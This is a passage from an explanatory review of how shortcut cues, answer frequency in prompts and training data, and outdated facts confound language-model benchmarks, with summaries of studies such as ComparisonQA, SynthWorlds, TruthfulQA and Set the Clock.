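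Four neural networks all scored lower on these questions than on the earlier CNN questions, which were not filtered in this way. Two of the networks add up evidence for an answer each time it appears in the passage, so they can benefit from repetition. Their scores fell by 13 and 17 points, while the other two networks' scores fell by 9 and 10. The network that scored highest on CNN, with 74%, scored 57% on the new questions, seven points below a network it had beaten on CNN. One would expect these results if counting an answer's appearances had helped on CNN. But the two sets also differ in the number of answer options and in how the questions were made, so filtering may not explain the whole drop in scores. The remaining questions were still answerable, since human annotators got 84 of a sample of 100 right.

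### Changing one thing in a question

Removing questions does not make the remaining conflict items resemble the agreeing ones. Paired questions are more closely matched because the two versions differ in only one respect. *ComparisonQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used pairs to study training frequency. Earlier researchers had found that models do worse on questions about obscure entities, but those questions might also have been harder for other reasons. *ComparisonQA* therefore used GPT-4o-mini to write questions that each fit both a well-known and an obscure entity of the same kind, such as two universities. The question and the options stay the same, but the correct option changes with the entity.

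They produced 283,455 such pairs. As a stand-in for training frequency, they counted an entity's relationships in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Every model they tested did worse on the obscure entities. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's from 93.9% to 86.5%.

These drops measure how much less the models know about obscure entities, because the frequency is that of the entity in the question. They do not estimate q, since a model could show a large drop without any tendency to choose common answers. The pairs also may not match perfectly in difficulty, because the answer for the obscure entity may be a rarer name. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that they control the frequency of the entity but not of all the knowledge a question requires.

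Multiple-choice questions can also give away the answer. Expert annotators checked 200 of the pairs and judged that 9.4% of the sound ones contained a giveaway. For example, one question asks where the Sydney O-Class Tram ran and lists Sydney as an option. To make a harder set with fewer giveaways, Zong and colleagues ran six open models on the questions about obscure entities. They kept questions that at least three of the models got wrong, and dropped the 20% on which the models were least uncertain. This reduced giveaways to 2.1%. Open models scored between 22% and 32% on the remaining 81,000 questions, where guessing gives 25%, but at least some of that poor performance comes from selecting questions that models had already got wrong.

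A separate check for lucky guesses reused questions that a model had answered correctly but with high uncertainty, or wrongly but with low uncertainty. The model had to judge each of the four options true or false, and it got credit only if all four judgements were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 55.9% on obscure entities and from 93.9% to 79.9% on well-known ones. Guessing doesn't account for the whole fall, because a model that judges each option with 90% accuracy, independently of the others, gets all four right only 66% of the time.

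### Inventing the names

Another way to control training frequency is to use names that the training text never connected with the facts. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) contains two versions of a collection of more than 6,000 documents. One version uses real names and the other uses invented ones, but the facts have the same structure and the sentences are otherwise identical. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The invented names are still recognisable as those of people, cities or universities, so a model can still use general knowledge, such as the fact that a university has students.

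Many of the questions require combining facts from several documents. One question is who the actor Ryan Reynolds's city of birth was named after. A model may already have learned that he was born in Vancouver and that the city is named after George Vancouver. In the invented version, the actor is Derek Veylan, so a model can get the answer only from the documents. The researchers define the knowledge advantage as accuracy with real names minus accuracy with invented ones. Giving the models the documents narrowed this gap but did not close it.

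The comparison matters because models can answer from memory even on tests designed to prevent it. The questions in MuSiQue, a 2021 test set, were meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying documents, but *SynthWorlds* reports that Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26% without them, on a measure that gives partial credit.

Cues within the prompt remain when the names are invented. The real and invented documents mention their answers equally often and in the same order, so a model could still pick the most repeated name in either version. Besides the benefit of remembered facts, the gap between the versions may include some difficulty with unfamiliar names.

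### Writing every combination

An author who writes the items from templates can make every combination of cues appear equally often without discarding questions. Statisticians call this a full factorial design. Here is a small one for the question "Where is the key?", whose answer is always the bag.

| Story | Last mentioned | Most often mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is blue. Mira moves a key from the drawer to the bag. | bag | bag |
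| The drawer is blue. Mira moves a key from the drawer to the bag. | bag | drawer |
| The bag is blue. Mira moves a key to the bag from the drawer. | drawer | bag |
| The drawer is blue. Mira moves a key to the bag from the drawer. | drawer | drawer |

Adding four more stories with "bag" and "drawer" swapped prevents a model from succeeding by always answering "bag". Across all eight stories, a model that always chooses the place mentioned last is right half the time, as is one that always chooses the place mentioned most often or least often. The stories have the same length and almost the same words, which makes it more plausible that p and g are equal on agreeing and conflict items. Researchers who test whether models can follow characters' beliefs counterbalance their stories in a similar way.

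Even this design confounds two cues. In every story, the place mentioned most often is also mentioned first, so a preference for the most repeated place would look the same as a preference for the first. Separating the two cues requires longer stories.

### A balanced study of comparisons

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, selected balanced sets from a large pool of questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The questions covered ten attributes: atomic number of elements, height of buildings, populations of cities and of countries, elevation of mountains, hotness of peppers, people's social media followings, length of rivers, capacity of stadiums and enrolment of universities. They tested ten models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They put each pair into 12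 prompts, using six wordings, three of which asked for the smaller of the two, with the names in both orders.

They also asked each model for the numbers separately, for example the length of each river. Ranking the two entities by these numbers gave the correct answer considerably more often than asking the model to compare them directly, so the models often compared two entities wrongly even though they could produce numbers that ranked them correctly. The difference may be overstated, because when a reply contained several valid numbers, the researchers' program took the one closest to the true value.

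The researchers then recorded four yes-or-no properties of every question. Three concern cues, and the fourth is whether the model's own numbers rank the two entities correctly. These properties can combine in 16 ways. For each prompt wording, the researchers found the combination with the fewest questions and drew that many from each of the others, so every property held in half of the resulting set, independently of the rest.

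To measure the effect of a property, they used the risk ratio, a measure from epidemiology:

RR = (accuracy when the property holds) / (accuracy when it does not)

A ratio of 1 means that the property makes no difference. For a cue, the ratio is A/C in the notation used earlier, which equals 1 + q/C, so it depends on C as well as on how often the model follows the cue. For example, q is 0.26 both for scores of 96% and 70% and for scores of 76% and 50%, but the ratio is 1.37 for the first pair and 1.52 for the second. Lehmann and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the ratios of different models.

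| Property | When it holds | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The larger entity comes first in the prompt | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, and the strongest of the three cues for every model |
| Popularity | The larger entity's pages get more views | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | The larger entity's name is closer in usage to words such as "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Own numbers | The model's own numbers rank the two correctly | Around 1.5 for the largest models |

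The researchers report the effect of order as the ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger, because the favoured position can differ between models and wordings. In most of the small and medium-sized models, order had a stronger effect than the model's own numbers. Order is a very simple form of recency in the prompt, since the second entity is more recent, but a model that prefers the first entity has the opposite of a recency bias.

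The effect of popularity is small and would be hard to notice without balancing. In the original pairs, the more popular country was the more populous one 68% of the time, and the figure for stadiums was 65%. But the more popular chemical element had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the best known.

#### Predicting a model's choices from the cues

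The risk ratios measure one property at a time. To test how well the cues together predict a model's choices, Lehmann and colleagues fitted a logistic regression using which entity was more popular and which was closer to words for large sizes. The regression could also learn a fixed preference for the first or second position. It correctly predicted between 59% and 70% of choices on average, depending on the language model. For the smallest models, this was better than predicting that the model would follow its own numbers. For larger models, the numbers predicted choices better, but the regression remained competitive.

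Very few choices disagreed with both the regression and the model's numbers. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with only two options, random choices would agree with at least one of two unrelated predictors 75% of the time.

Cases where the two predictors disagree are more informative. Larger models' comparisons tended to agree with their numbers when the numbers were far apart and reasonably accurate, and with the cues otherwise. The smallest models showed little of this pattern. Lehmann and colleagues argue that this explains why a larger model can compare entities better than a smaller one with more accurate numbers. The explanation is plausible, but as they note, this part of the analysis does not identify causes.

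When both predictors pointed to the same answer, the researchers swapped the order of the two names. Almost all models kept their answer in about 30% of these cases, even though the regression now predicted the other one, so order had not decided those answers. The small and medium-sized models often changed their answer to match the new order.

#### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

The researchers also let the three Qwen3 models write out their reasoning in up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the share of answers that agreed with the models' own numbers rose by almost the same amount. For the two larger models, the effects of all three cues became negligible in the balanced sets. For the smallest model, order had somewhat less effect but remained decisive, and the effects of the other two cues changed little.

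The written reasoning did not always produce the answer. In many of the samples the researchers read, the model seemed to pick an answer first and then give numbers to support it. In others, it used different numbers from those it gave when asked directly. For example, when asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. While reasoning, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly concluded that Mount Davis was lower. Mount Davis is actually 979 metres high.

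### What balancing cannot exclude

A balanced design protects only against the cues its author thought of. In the eight factorial stories about the key, a model can get every answer right by choosing the place that follows the word "to". That rule would fail if Mira only planned to move the key to the bag, but none of the eight stories includes an abandoned plan. Someone who checked only that recency and repetition were balanced would conclude that the model had tracked the key's location.

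Lehmann and colleagues calculated how strong an unmeasured cue would have to be to explain away their results. They used the E-value, which for a risk ratio above 1 is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The order effect in Qwen3-1.7B has an E-value of 3.28, so an unmeasured cue could fully explain it only if that cue had a risk ratio of at least 3.28 with both order and correct answers. This seems unlikely, because every pair appears in both orders. The E-values for popularity and co-occurrence are only about 1.1 to 1.6, so a fairly weak unmeasured cue could explain those effects.

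Adding more cues to the design helps only up to a point. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* argues that even balancing every word would be insufficient, because more powerful models exploit smaller correlations. It also warns that a fully balanced set may lose useful information about common sense and the world. The more popular country is usually the more populous one, so popularity is a reasonable basis for a guess by a model that hasn't learned either population.

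Balancing can also discard most of the data. For OLMo2-32B, Lehmann and colleagues kept only 96 of 4,704 country questions, an average of one for each combination of properties in each prompt wording. Thousands of questions remained for most of the other attributes, so the overall averages are much more reliable than the results for countries. In half of the remaining questions, by design, the model's own numbers put the two entities in the wrong order, so many of these questions probably involve close values or obscure places. Accuracy on such a set is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions. To estimate that, a tester has to weight the results by how often each combination occurs in actual use.

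Removing one cue can create another. Onishi and colleagues limited the accuracy of each of their four rules separately. A question that several rules answer correctly counts against several limits, so removing those questions first keeps the most questions overall. Questions on which several rules agree on a wrong answer count against none of the limits, so all of them can stay. In the finished set, agreement between the rules may therefore mean that their answer is wrong. A model trained on these questions could learn to avoid a person who is mentioned both first and most often, even though each rule alone does no better than guessing.

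## How often a fact appeared in training

Counting how often a fact appeared in training is harder than counting how often an answer appears in a prompt, which a tester can read in full. Training text runs to billions or trillions of tokens, and most developers keep it private. Researchers therefore mostly study the few models whose training text is public, such as GPT-J and OLMo, or use a stand-in for frequency such as Wikipedia page views.

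Studies usually find that models answer more accurately when the fact is common in the training data. The model may have learned these facts because they appeared more often. But common facts may also be easier for some other reason, or the model may be guessing common answers, which are often right. The correlation is compatible with all three explanations.

### What to count

The simplest count is how often a term appears. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. A count of "24" includes prices, dates and page numbers, and it misses "twenty-four". It doesn't show whether 24 appeared in a multiplication, so they also counted pairs of numbers within five words of each other.

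Researchers usually measure how often a fact appeared in training by counting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For example, for the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, count documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names to entries in a database, so that different names for the same person count together. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

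To check these counts, they read one matching document for each of 300 trivia questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The remaining 40% mentioned both names but didn't help answer the question. A page about a Hotel Dante in Florence might be one example. The count also misses documents that state the fact without using both names, for instance by calling Florence "the Tuscan capital".

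The number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer predicts accuracy better than the count for either name. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the frequency of either name. A model can be trained on many documents about Dante and many about Florence without learning that he was born there.

Page views are much easier to obtain than counts from training data, but they measure what people look up. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with how often entities were mentioned in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, locations, organisations, artworks and products) and kept the 200 most and 200 least mentioned of each. The rank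 correlation between page views and mentions averaged 0.755, where 1 means both put the entities in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

Among the 200 least mentioned entities, however, it was only 0.101, and among the 200 most mentioned it was 0.408. The overall figure is high partly because the sample leaves out entities with middling mention counts, so any measure that separates famous entities from obscure ones will do well. Page views can do that, but they hardly help to rank the obscure entities, for which researchers most need to know whether a fact appeared in training.

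### Early results on numbers and trivia

Razeghi and colleagues asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points. Even the least frequent numbers appeared millions of times in the training text.

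Razeghi and colleagues doubted that a model with such gaps was reasoning, since someone who knows how to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. They didn't claim that frequency caused the gaps. The gaps could also arise because common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 67 however often one has seen either. The difference between 23 and 24 is harder to explain by size or roundness, because the two numbers are nearly the same size but accuracy on them differed by more than 20 points.

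The gap disappeared when the same model converted decades to years, which only takes adding a zero. Its accuracy was 99.6% after eight examples. The model may have learned a rule that works for any number, but a score that high leaves almost no room for a gap whether or not it did.

Kandpal and colleagues tested models on factual questions without giving them an accompanying passage. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to over 55% as the number of relevant training documents went from 10 to 10,000. Larger models did better at every frequency. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of model size, and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer them well. That is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model they fitted,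 so the estimate is more useful as an indication of how slowly BLOOM models improved on rare facts than as a forecast for models trained in other ways.

These results come from models from 2021 and 2022, so the accuracies are a poor guide to how current models perform. The methods are still useful, and researchers have since applied them to models whose developers release both the training text and copies of the model saved during training.

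### Following facts through OLMo's training

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages, including capitals, birthplaces and religions, through the training of OLMo-7B. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was already 0.95 after 30,000 training steps, and was 0.93 after 400,000 steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens.

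A correlation of 0.93 overstates how well frequency predicts whether the model knows a particular fact. The model either recalls a given fact or doesn't, so a probability of recall has to come from a group of facts, and averaging over groups removes most of the variation between individual facts. Suppose a model recalls 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the facts in four equally large groups, each ten times as frequent as the one before. The correlation between log frequency and recall is then 1 for the group averages but only 0.45 for the individual answers.

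Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers. For each language, they chose the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. The table compares this rule with one that makes the same prediction for every fact. It uses their counts after they removed facts whose names are spelled the same in several of the languages.

| Language | Frequency threshold, % correct | Same prediction for every fact, % correct |
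|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 82.5 | 82.5 (always "not recalled") |
| Chinese | 74.6 | 73.7 (always "not recalled") |
| English | 82.2 | 81.7 (always "recalled") |
| French | 62.4 | 60.4 (always "recalled") |
| Spanish | 58.5 | 53.3 (always "recalled") |

The largest gain among the 12 languages, in Spanish, is only about five points. The thresholds were also tested on the same facts used to choose them, which favors them. So frequency predicts the average well but is a poor guide to whether this model knows a particular fact.

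Pooling the languages probably strengthens the correlation too. Most of the English facts are frequent, and the model recalls about 82% of them, while most of the Arabic facts are rare, and it recalls about 18%. Part of that difference may arise because the model handles Arabic questions worse in general. But Liu and colleagues found the same upward trend within individual languages, so differences between languages can't fully explain the correlation.

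The Arabic results also show a weakness in the counts. Of the 210 Arabic facts the model recalled, 209 fell below the threshold. Liu and colleagues think the model learned many of these from English text, which a search for the Arabic names would miss.

### Popularity judgments and familiar names

Models seem to retain some information about how often entities appeared in training. Mozafari and colleagues asked two OLMo 3 models which of two entities was more popular, and turned the answers into rankings. The average correlation between these rankings and the number of training mentions was 0.737 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.795 for the 32-billion-parameter model. When the models instead scored each entity from 0 to 1,000, the average correlations were 0.614 and 0.753.

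Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow training frequency more closely than Wikipedia popularity. The correlations they report don't show this, because they compare both the models' rankings and page views with training mentions, but never with each other. The results for rare entities are more convincing. For these, training mentions had a correlation of about 0.3 with the models' rankings and 0.1 with page views, so the models had learned something about frequency that page views don't capture. This information would let a model use popularity as a cue, as some models do slightly when they compare rivers or stadiums.

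*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also reason better about names that appeared more often in training. The test used 100 documents, mostly from Wikipedia, with 12 questions on each. The researchers made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the names, dates and numbers while keeping the structure. All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

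The drop should be larger for documents with more common names if familiarity with the names explains it. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the only model checked, the correlation between how common the names were and the size of the drop was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. This is slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction and compatible with no relationship.

Tighidet and colleagues say that this doesn't rule out an effect of exposure, and the test was not sensitive. They chose famous topics, so few documents would have had only obscure names. They also averaged the raw counts within each document, which lets one very common name such as "France" outweigh thirty rare ones. The names may also be only part of the cause. On questions whose answers stayed the same, replacing only the names lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 3.8 points, but for Qwen3.5-35B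 the clear drop, of 4.5 points, came from replacing only the numbers and dates.

Still, the result suggests that frequency doesn't explain everything. When the document is in the prompt, the model doesn't need to recall the fact, and how often the names appeared in training seems to matter much less.

### Testing whether exposure teaches the fact

The most direct way to test whether exposure matters is to change the training text. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They chose 100 trivia questions from each frequency range, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few.

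Both models were asked the same questions, so the drop can't have come from common facts being easier to ask about. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably accounts for a little of the drop. The experiment also compares having the documents with having none, so it doesn't show how much the thousandth document adds to the first 999.

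In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into their training data. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, as either exact copies or paraphrases. Throughout training, they measured the log-probability of phrases that completed sentences about the passages.

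Each exposure produced an immediate rise in log-probability, followed by a decline. To measure the decline, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the rise was left:

share retained = (later value − value before first exposure) / (peak after last exposure − value before first exposure)

If the log-probability of a phrase rises from −8 to a peak of −5 and then falls to −6.5, the model has retained 1.5/3, or half, of its gain. Ten exact copies produced a larger rise than ten paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were at about the same level. With paraphrases, the model gained almost as much on reworded sentences as on sentences taken directly from a passage, so it learned more than the exact wording.

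This is good evidence that exposure itself teaches facts, since the facts were new and the researchers controlled how often each appeared. Chang and colleagues also use the decline to explain why models recall so few rare facts. If the gain from one exposure is lost before the next, the gains never add up. Two facts that appear equally often could therefore have different chances of recall, depending on how their appearances are spaced. However, the experiment doesn't show how many exposures a model needs to answer a question correctly, because a phrase can become far more probable and still be less probable than a wrong answer.

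### Are common facts easier?

Exposure has an effect, but it may not explain the whole correlation. Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions with fewer relevant documents are harder by comparing how well human annotators answered questions from another set, Natural Questions. The annotators did best on questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text, and Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the articles on rare subjects were shorter and the questions simpler. So the comparison shows that questions about rare facts are not harder to understand, but not whether the facts themselves would be as easy to remember as common ones after the same number of exposures. For example, a birthplace that matches a person's name may be easier to learn than one that doesn't.

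### Guessing the common answer

Frequency can also raise accuracy on facts the model has not learned. Suppose a test covers the birthplaces of 100 writers, 40 of them born in London and the other 60 each in a different town. A model that always answers "London" scores 100% on the writers born in London and 0% on the rest. Its accuracy rises steeply with the frequency of the answer, although it has learned nothing about any of the writers.

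*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* looks for answers of this kind with three filters. One catches answers that share words with the subject. Another catches answers that a person's name suggests, such as South Korea for someone called Kye Ji-Su. A third catches answers that the question's wording prompts whatever the subject, such as "London" after "was born in". The study also asks each question in several ways, and treats an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings and as a guess if it appears for only one.

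The researchers asked about invented people to collect clear cases of models relying on heuristics. A model can't have memorised facts about invented people, so a confident answer must come from something else. The researchers collected more than 8,000 such answers from each of three models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. These models therefore readily give confident answers without a memorised fact to draw on, but the count doesn't measure how often they do so on an ordinary test.

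The study also examined 1,209 items that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, which earlier research on how models recall facts had relied on. It judged that the model probably used heuristics to answer 510 of them (42%), and that it was unlikely to have memorised 365, because few people looked up their subjects. Since this second judgment relies on page views, popularity is one of the conditions for entering the study's category of "exact recall". Using that category to show that models recall frequent facts better would therefore be circular.

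Guessing contributes more when there are fewer possible answers. It probably explains little of the result on TriviaQA, where a model would have to pick the right name from thousands. The answer's own frequency also stopped predicting accuracy there once the subject and answer rarely appeared together. Guessing may explain more of OLMo's surprising successes in languages other than English, which were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. Liu and colleagues attribute these successes to learning from English. They found that the model's representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these successes than for the rare facts it got wrong. That supports their explanation, but with so few continents to choose from, some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

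### When the popular answer is false

A model that always chooses the popular answer fails on questions about common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* from 817 such questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They wrote questions that they expected some people to answer falsely, tried them on GPT-3, and removed most of those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model.

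The most truthful model that Lin, Hilton and Evans tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. Selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong should lower GPT-3's score, but larger models were also less truthful in another family, where a model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one with 125 million. On ordinary trivia questions with similar wording, larger models did better. The researchers argued that larger models had become better at imitating what people write, including their mistakes.

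The trend did not last. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions after pretraining, but much better after further training on human feedback. So a model can learn to reject a popular falsehood that it learned in pretraining.

High scores on *TruthfulQA* are now hard to interpret. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. Turner and Kurzeja also showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that simple rules could pick the right option in the original multiple-choice version about 80% of the time without seeing the question. An official new version, released in response, has two options per question.

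A more basic limitation for studying frequency is that Lin, Hilton and Evans did not count how often the true and false answers appeared in the training text. The false answer to the question about watermelon seeds may be more common than the true one, but many of the pages that mention it do so to correct it. A fair test of whether models prefer the more frequent answer would need those counts, or training text in which the researchers set the frequencies themselves.

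### Frequency in the score itself

Word frequency can affect a score even when a test doesn't measure factual knowledge. Researchers often measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. Part of a word's surprisal reflects only how common the word is, regardless of context, as with raw log-probabilities in fill-in scoring.

Suppose someone uses surprisal to measure how novel a metaphor is, and compares "Her apology was a bandage" with "Her apology was a poultice". In this invented example, a model gives "bandage" a probability of 1 in 100,000 without context and "poultice" 1 in 10 million. The sentence makes each word 100 times more probable. The surprisal is 10.0 bits for "bandage" and 16.6 bits for "poultice", and the whole difference comes from how common the two words are. People may also rate the second metaphor as more novel because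 the word is unusual. Surprisal would then correlate with their ratings even if the model could not distinguish novel metaphors from familiar ones.

One remedy is to compare uses of the same word, such as "The company devoured its rivals" and "The fog devoured its rivals". The overall frequency of "devoured" is the same in both, so any difference in surprisal comes from the context. The insertion experiments have the same advantage, because Chang and colleagues compared each phrase with itself before and after the model was trained on the fact.

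## How recent a fact is: its date and its place in training

A count of how often a fact appears in the training text doesn't show when the fact was true. This matters little for a fixed fact like Dante's birthplace, but many questions have answers that change over time, such as who runs a company or governs a state. A company chair who serves for ten years is covered in ten years of news reports. Her successor may have only a few months of coverage when a developer collects the training text, so the outdated answer appears much more often than the correct one.

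Suppose a port authority has had three chairs, and the training text of a model ends in June 2025. The counts are invented.

| Chair | In office | Documents naming the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | 2009 to 2019 | 9,000 |
| Said | 2019 to 2024 | 2,000 |
| Nair | since January 2025 | 150 |

A model that answered in proportion to these counts would say "Brandt" 81% of the time and "Nair" about 1% of the time. The next table compares three rules on questions about three dates.

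| Rule | Chair in 2015? | Chair in 2022? | Chair in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent holder | Brandt | Brandt | Brandt |
| Latest holder | Nair | Nair | Nair |
| Holder at the date asked about | Brandt | Said | Nair |

A test that asks only about the present can identify a model that picks the most frequent name. But it can't distinguish a model that always names the latest chair from one that works out who held the post on the date in question, because both answer "Nair". The question about 2015 can't distinguish the model that picks the most frequent name from the one that works out the answer, because the most frequent chair is also the right one. The three models give three different answers only to the question about 2022.

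A model could answer even that question with a subtler frequency rule. Documents that mention 2022 and a chair will mostly name Said, so the model could choose the name that appears most often with that year, without representing terms of office.

The newer answer can also be the more frequent one. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) point out in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that the web contains more documents from recent years than from earlier ones, so a model may fail to learn facts from earlier periods. To know which answer is more frequent, a tester has to count how often each appears in the training data.

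### Recent models, older answers

Dhingra and colleagues trained two versions of T5, a Google language model, on the same shuffled news articles from 2010 to 2018. Only one version received the year with each text. They tested both on statements such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for…", whose correct completion changes over time. The version with years scored 29.6 and the other 28.1 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. When only the version with years was right, the other had often given a name that was more prominent in the training period.

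That is what the most-frequent rule predicts, but it is based on reading examples rather than counting names. Part of the gap also arises because the second version gets no year in the prompt, so it has to give the same answer for 2012, when Ronaldo played for Real Madrid, as for 2019, when he played for Juventus.

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested larger models on 20,148 questions made from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked the questions without a date and compared the replies with each year's correct answers. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its replies best matched the answers for 2019.

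The model had learned many newer answers that it wasn't giving. The 70-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 17.2 against the answers for 2022. Asking for the answer "as of year 2022", after five worked examples with answers from that year, raised the score to 27.4. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, raised it to 27.9 without any dates in the prompt. The fine-tuning and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model can't simply have copied the new answers. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years generally didn't produce the shift, which suggests practice with the question format wasn't responsible.

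Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the model towards six different years. When each copy was tested on its own year, the 2019 copy did best. They suggest that the training text contained too little about the most recent facts. The text for 2022 was certainly incomplete, but that doesn't explain why the 2019 copy also beat the 2021 copy. Their explanation is plausible, but they could not check it because they did not have Llama 2's training text.

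More recent results are similar. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) measured how often models preferred an older fact even though they could produce the newer one when the prompt mentioned the time. The rates for four open models ranged from 4.1% to 10.3%. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models did worse on French trivia questions about recent decades than on historical or timeless ones, though the drop was smaller for several larger models. It offers much the same explanation as Zhao and colleagues, that encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat older facts more. But questions about different periods may differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the first paper's result is better evidence of a preference for older answers.

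### Asking about dates in the past

Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, controlled for a name's overall frequency by keeping the answer the same and changing the date in the question. For example, a model should give "Barack Obama" a higher probability after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998. A model that ignored the date would favour the correct date only about half the time.

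One study tested 18 models on 2,003 well-known facts that had stopped being true before 2021. The best five preferred the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons, so the date clearly affects the answer. But even the best model ranked every correct date above every wrong date for only 6% of the facts. This standard is strict, since a single error in a long series of comparisons counts as failure.

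The method controls for how often a name appears, but not for how often it appears with a particular year. The models also gave fairly high probabilities to years in which a term began or ended. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that this is because texts mention those years most often in connection with the fact. If so, this would be an example of the subtler frequency rule.

### A dataset of office-holders and owners

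In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs and owners from 2010 to 2026. The questions came from Wikidata, a public database that records when each holder started and finished. They tested six models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs (the dates when their training text ends) from September 2022 to June 2024. They defined five classes of answer, one of them correct. The examples come from Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

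| Class | Did the correct holder take over after the cutoff? | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The correct holder | Carney for the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | A wrong holder who had left by the cutoff | Toshiba, not Sharp, as owner of Dynabook in 2020 |
| Stale-recall | Yes | A holder who had left by the cutoff | Tuchel, not Luis Enrique, as coach of PSG in 2026 |
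| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf, not Shapiro, as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Someone who never held the post | Bilić, not Jelavić, as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 |

The stale-recall and obsolete-current classes are most relevant to the port authority example. In both, the correct holder took over too late for the training text to include the change, so the best a model can do is name the holder at its cutoff. The published counts for the six models add up to 850 answers that named a real holder. Of these, 396 named the holder at the cutoff and 454, slightly more than half, named someone who had left before then.

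A preference for frequent names would produce this result, but so would ignorance of the latest change. A random choice among the holders of a post would also favour earlier ones, because there is only one holder at the cutoff and there are often several before that. A third kind of error was far more common than either, with 2,139 answers that matched nobody on record.

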